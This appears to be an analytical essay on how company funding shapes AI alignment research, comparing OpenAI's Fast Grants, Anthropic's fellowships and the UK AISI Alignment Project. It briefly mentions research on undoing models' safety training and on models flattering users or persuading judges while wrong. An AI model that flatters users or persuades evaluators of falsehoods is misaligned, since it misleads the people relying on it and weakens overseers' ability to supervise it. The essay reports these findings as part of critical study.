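A company can shape a field without changing any researcher's mind, by funding those whose views and methods already suit it and not interfering with their work. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection." Its example is pharmaceutical companies that supported scientists whose methods tended to make drugs for irregular heartbeats look safe and effective. The funding helped those scientists become prominent.

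OpenAI had 2,700 applicants for 50 Fast Grants, so it could easily have made this kind of selection. Suppose half of the applicants wanted to improve existing alignment methods and the other half wanted to show that those methods can't work. If OpenAI had picked 40 people from the first half and 10 from the second, 80% of the funded projects would have been about improving existing methods. The acceptance rates would have been 3% and 0.7%, both low enough that a rejected applicant would have put the rejection down to bad luck.

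Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI favored applicants whose results were unlikely to embarrass AI companies without seeing the rejected applications, which only OpenAI has. The known winners include Xiangyu Qi, who had already published on how to break a chatbot's safety training. His award shows that OpenAI did not exclude everyone whose results might embarrass an AI company, but one winner isn't enough to rule out a milder preference.

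Mentors have the most direct influence on what outside researchers study, though mentoring is meant to involve some steering. Anthropic's fellows have worked on topics that interest their mentors, such as Leike's interest in weak-to-strong generalization, whereas OpenAI had little say over a Fast Grants project once it had paid for it.

Funding's influence on research topics matters more if it outlasts the fellowship. Fellows may take a mentor's project for the training and then move to other topics. Berman, Williams and Cohen interviewed 90 academics for *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* and describe them as both using and resisting industry interests. Comparing fellows' publications in the two years before and after their fellowships would show how many kept working on their mentors' topics.

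Limited access to company data can restrict a study even when the researchers choose the question. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of Meta, which owns Instagram. Meta's internal research found that posts close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Meta later agreed to share data on teenage users with four outside laboratories, but the agreement doesn't allow the researchers to ask for the content those users saw. Even flawless work could therefore miss the harm that Meta had found.

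Outsiders who study AI have a similar problem because, according to Strauss and colleagues, only the companies have records of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents and fine-tuning data. A fellow with API access can show that a model flatters people in invented conversations, but not how often it flatters paying customers. Lack of access can't fully explain the neglect of these topics, however. The companies have all of this data, yet the high-risk areas made up an even smaller share of their published papers than of the universities'. They may be studying the problems privately.

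### Do funded researchers avoid unwelcome findings?

A more serious objection is that researchers avoid results their funder would dislike. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. The industry's research council boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research that led to nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking, and the people who controlled the money, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive.

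Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received money directly from a large technology company, a category that included OpenAI. Another 16 had published too little about their funding to be classified. The share was also 58% among AI professors with known funding (48 of 83). Abdalla and Abdalla believe that the money distorts research even if nobody intends it to, but they did not test whether funded professors reached different conclusions.

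Later studies are larger but also don't establish whether company funding shapes what researchers study. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analyzed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded about 10% of the papers published from 2018 to 2022. Of the company-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of papers with none. Company-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. However, companies may simply fund good laboratories, and the data end before the Fast Grants began. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found a conflict of interest in about a third of peer-reviewed papers on language processing, but declined to call that a problem in itself.

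The best evidence on whether company funding affects researchers' choice of topics comes from research on social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 papers in leading journals for recent funding from, work with or employment at Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but a reader could identify them from the paper itself in only 20%. Papers with ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work. One would expect this pattern if companies prefer research that attributes problems to users rather than to products.

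However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues couldn't tell whether company money changed researchers' interests or went to people who already had the interests the companies wanted. Their own disclosures show how hard it is to avoid industry money. Google and Meta had paid for accommodation at conferences that some of them attended, and Microsoft had funded a research center that two of them belong to.

Funders can also affect results through choices that are reasonable on their own. A 2025 essay by Bak-Coleman and colleagues compares the standards of evidence used in two studies involving Meta. In a study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with p below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large less than 10% of the time. In a study of the 2020 American election, people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump, with a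 p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076, and the researchers treated the effect as not significant. Such corrections are good practice, but the corrected result would still have met the 0.1 threshold used in the well-being study.

Alignment researchers make similar choices. Qi and colleagues had to decide how bad an answer must be to count as harmful, and the Anthropic team that built automated researchers had to decide how much general ability a model could lose. There is no sign that a funder pushed for either threshold. But in a company-funded fellowship, a mentor employed by the company may help set such thresholds, and a fellow who hopes for a job there has a reason not to challenge them.

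One reply to the objection is that OpenAI expected Fast Grants winners to make their results public, which makes it harder to hide a bad result. But without a public list of projects, outsiders can't tell whether a result is missing. Medical researchers register clinical trials before they begin for this reason, and AI companies could do the same with grants at almost no cost. Still, no publication rule helps with experiments that researchers never propose.

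Company-funded researchers have also exposed weaknesses in commercial developers' models. With OpenAI's grant, Qi and colleagues showed how easily safety training can be undone in models from Meta and Google. Because those companies compete with OpenAI, this is weak evidence that researchers will publish findings unfavorable to their funder. Anthropic's fellows and staff provided better evidence when they published reasons to doubt Claude Sonnet 4.5's good safety score and reported that a promising training method hardly improved Claude Sonnet 4.

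A company can learn from findings like these and would rather hear about them from a fellow than from a customer, which is an important difference from the tobacco industry. It would be much less happy to read that it should not have released a model, or that its whole approach to alignment can't work. None of the known Fast Grants papers was designed to test claims like those, so they can't show whether OpenAI would have tolerated such a result.

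Companies know about problems that outsiders can't see. A mentor who has read internal test results can steer a fellow away from a flaw the company has already fixed and toward one it hasn't. This is an advantage for a newcomer with four months to work. But the mentor can only do this if the company lets them discuss the flaw, and companies are probably most secretive about the most embarrassing flaws.

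### Is the Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship about alignment?

In its Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship, Anthropic names the fields, picks the fellows, matches each one to a project and controls the tools. The fellows don't start until January 2027, so the evidence about the program comes mostly from the job posting. The posting doesn't make clear whether they will do alignment research or capabilities research, meaning work that makes a model better at its tasks.

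The argument for alignment starts with the questions the fellows will study. Anthropic includes AI safety among the subjects that have no single checkable answer. If people are going to rely on a model's advice in such subjects, someone has to find out when its reasoning is sound and when it is only persuasive. A philosopher can judge a moral argument better than most programmers can. Hard ethical cases could also show whether Claude changes its view to please whoever is asking. Models with better judgment might help automate alignment research, since models did poorly at comparing research proposals in Anthropic's TASTE study.

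Anthropic writes that fellows will "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities in their field." None of the listed duties mentions alignment. Applicants must be excited about AI that reasons well but need not be interested in making it safe. In one sample project, an economist writes problems "with ground truth," or known correct answers, which avoids the difficulty that supposedly justifies the program. A company with no interest in alignment would pay for most of this work, because law firms and consultancies would buy the result.

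The training could make Claude harder to supervise. If a law professor's scoring guide rewards persuasive writing, Claude may learn to persuade law professors even when it is wrong. RLHF has the same weakness, which better-qualified judges reduce but don't eliminate.

What a test measures depends largely on how it is scored. Suppose a user asks Claude for a memo supporting a weak legal claim. A scoring guide that gives points for finding the best precedents measures legal skill, while one that deducts points when Claude omits a precedent that hurts the user's case measures honesty. The second kind becomes more important as Claude gets better at law. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing the tests and scoring guides.

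Judging by the posting, the fellowship is mainly capabilities work with some uses in alignment. It would also recruit fellows into alignment if they kept working on problems like the omitted precedent after the program ends in May 2027. Even those who go straight back to their universities will have a financial tie to disclose, because scholars of law and policy often advise governments, and some will be asked how to regulate companies like Anthropic.

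### Letting someone else choose

A company can give up some of its influence by letting another institution decide how to spend its money. The table compares who controls each part of the process in the company programs and in the Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Program | Topics | Choice of people | Shaping the project | What researchers can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
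| Fast Grants | OpenAI | OpenAI | grantee | public models |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | OpenAI | fellow, with an OpenAI mentor | API credits, no internal systems |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic | Anthropic | mentor and fellow | mostly public models |
| Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, to suit the fellow | Claude and internal testing tools |
| Alignment Project | UK AISI and its advisers | UK AISI, with possible scoring by funders | researcher, with help from UK AISI staff | cloud computing |

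UK AISI's choice of topics differs from a company's. It wrote that it had deliberately focused on areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. The staff who help applicants with their proposals also don't sit on the panel that assesses them, whereas an Anthropic mentor can propose a project, supervise it and then recommend the fellow for a job.

OpenAI says its contribution doesn't influence the selection process. That is plausible for the first round, because UK AISI had already vetted the projects that OpenAI's money helped fund. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder in that round to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. Anthropic had this right as one of the original funders, though there is no public evidence that it used it. OpenAI will have the same right if the rule stays in place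 for later rounds.

A government institute has conflicts of interest to manage too. The UK AI Security Institute lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the seven expert advisers who guide the Alignment Project's research focus. It also announced that LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded, was among the project's first 60 winners. Nothing public indicates that Bengio took part in that decision, and the institute promised in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review. In a field this small, though, many of the people best qualified to advise will also want grants.

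The UK AISI program's extra distance from companies makes it harder for some newcomers to enter. A lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host organization, so most doctoral students can only join someone else's project, whereas OpenAI offered them their own fellowships. UK AISI also warned career changers that they were less likely to win funding without evidence that they had delivered relevant work. It normally pays each month's costs after the month ends, which is easier for a university to manage than for someone who has just left a job. The Fast Grants had a clearer rule on publication, while UK AISI decides on any restrictions case by case, depending on the funder and the project.

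The institute also cannot give researchers data that the companies keep private. Its grantees can get computing time from Amazon, but they would still need OpenAI's cooperation to find out how often ChatGPT flatters its real users. Strauss and colleagues propose graded access, in which vetted academics would get limited samples of usage records, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Researchers could then study a company's products without being accepted into its program.
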